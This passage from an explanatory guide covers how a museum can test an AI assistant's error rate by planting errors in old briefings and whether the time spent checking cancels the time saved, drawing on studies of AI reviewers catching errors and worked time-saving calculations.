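so about 2 remain. At 93% there would probably be none left, and at 35% there would be 7 or 8. Planting ten errors in each of four old briefings and finding 28 of the 40 would narrow the rate to between about 53% and 83%.

The staff member should also count false alarms, because a reviewer that flags every sentence will find most of the planted errors. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, but nobody checked them.

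Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote contradictions into research papers, and people judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't follow smoothly from the sentences around them, which can make an error easier to spot. The systems also found contradictions of a paper's main claims more often than contradictions of minor details. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection usually rose as errors became more blatant. The museum's figure is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and it will be more realistic if the staff member reuses real mistakes from earlier drafts.

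In the same study, two open-weight models built specifically to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the planted errors even in that field, which shows why testing is worthwhile.

The museum has to repeat the test when the model changes, and a newer model may not do better. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 found 59, though he warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences. Some providers also update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun the test every few months.

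### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If the full review takes nearly five hours, the staff member might reasonably ask whether the assistant saved any time. The answer depends on how long the briefing would have taken by hand:

time saved = time by hand − (time to write the request + time to check + time to repair).

Suppose the staff member would take 12 hours to write the briefing by hand. With the assistant, the request and repairs take 70 minutes and the checking takes 289, for a total of 359 minutes, or about half the time. If the staff member could have written the briefing in six hours, using the assistant would save almost no time.

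The comparison slightly favors writing by hand, because a briefing written that way needs review too. The finance officer's list, the spreadsheet and the test reader would take 75 of the 289 minutes either way. But someone who writes from sources has already read them, so much of the source check is extra work created by using the assistant.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis by an independent researcher, works out the limits for the tasks in *GDPval*. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to write one. Experts rated its drafts better than human work 39% of the time. If they redo the other 61% from scratch, the speedup is

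404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12.

If no draft needs repairs, the speedup is 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6. The 109 minutes is the time experts spent grading, so an ordinary review might be quicker. Review time limits the speedup even when the draft is perfect, so OpenAI's claim that models do these tasks about 100 times faster is a poor guide to how much time a user will save.

Skipping the review can also take more time than it saves, because somebody has to deal with the errors later. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. In 30% of the drafts, one figure was wrong. When he told the reviewer this, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the times given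 in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. This was a small test of one model and doesn't show how people behave, but the finance officer could easily make the same mistake after a few good briefings.

In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer loses more time by trusting a draft too much than by trusting it too little. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses 7 minutes. The model assumes at most one important error per draft, so these figures are only a rough guide.

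Making a check quicker is usually better than dropping it. If the staff member supplies the sources and the assistant gives a page number and quotation for every claim, the support check might take three minutes per citation instead of six, which would save 33 minutes. The museum can also limit the assistant to work that is much quicker to check than to write, such as a table of opening hours, but perhaps not a section on why the neighbourhood wants a museum.

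A long enough run of error-free drafts could justify skipping the review, but at four briefings a year, the museum would need about 75 years to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error. That confidence requires about 300 fully checked briefings in a row with no errors, all of the same kind and from the same model. In general, the number needed to show that the share of drafts with an error is below *q* is about 3 ÷ *q*.
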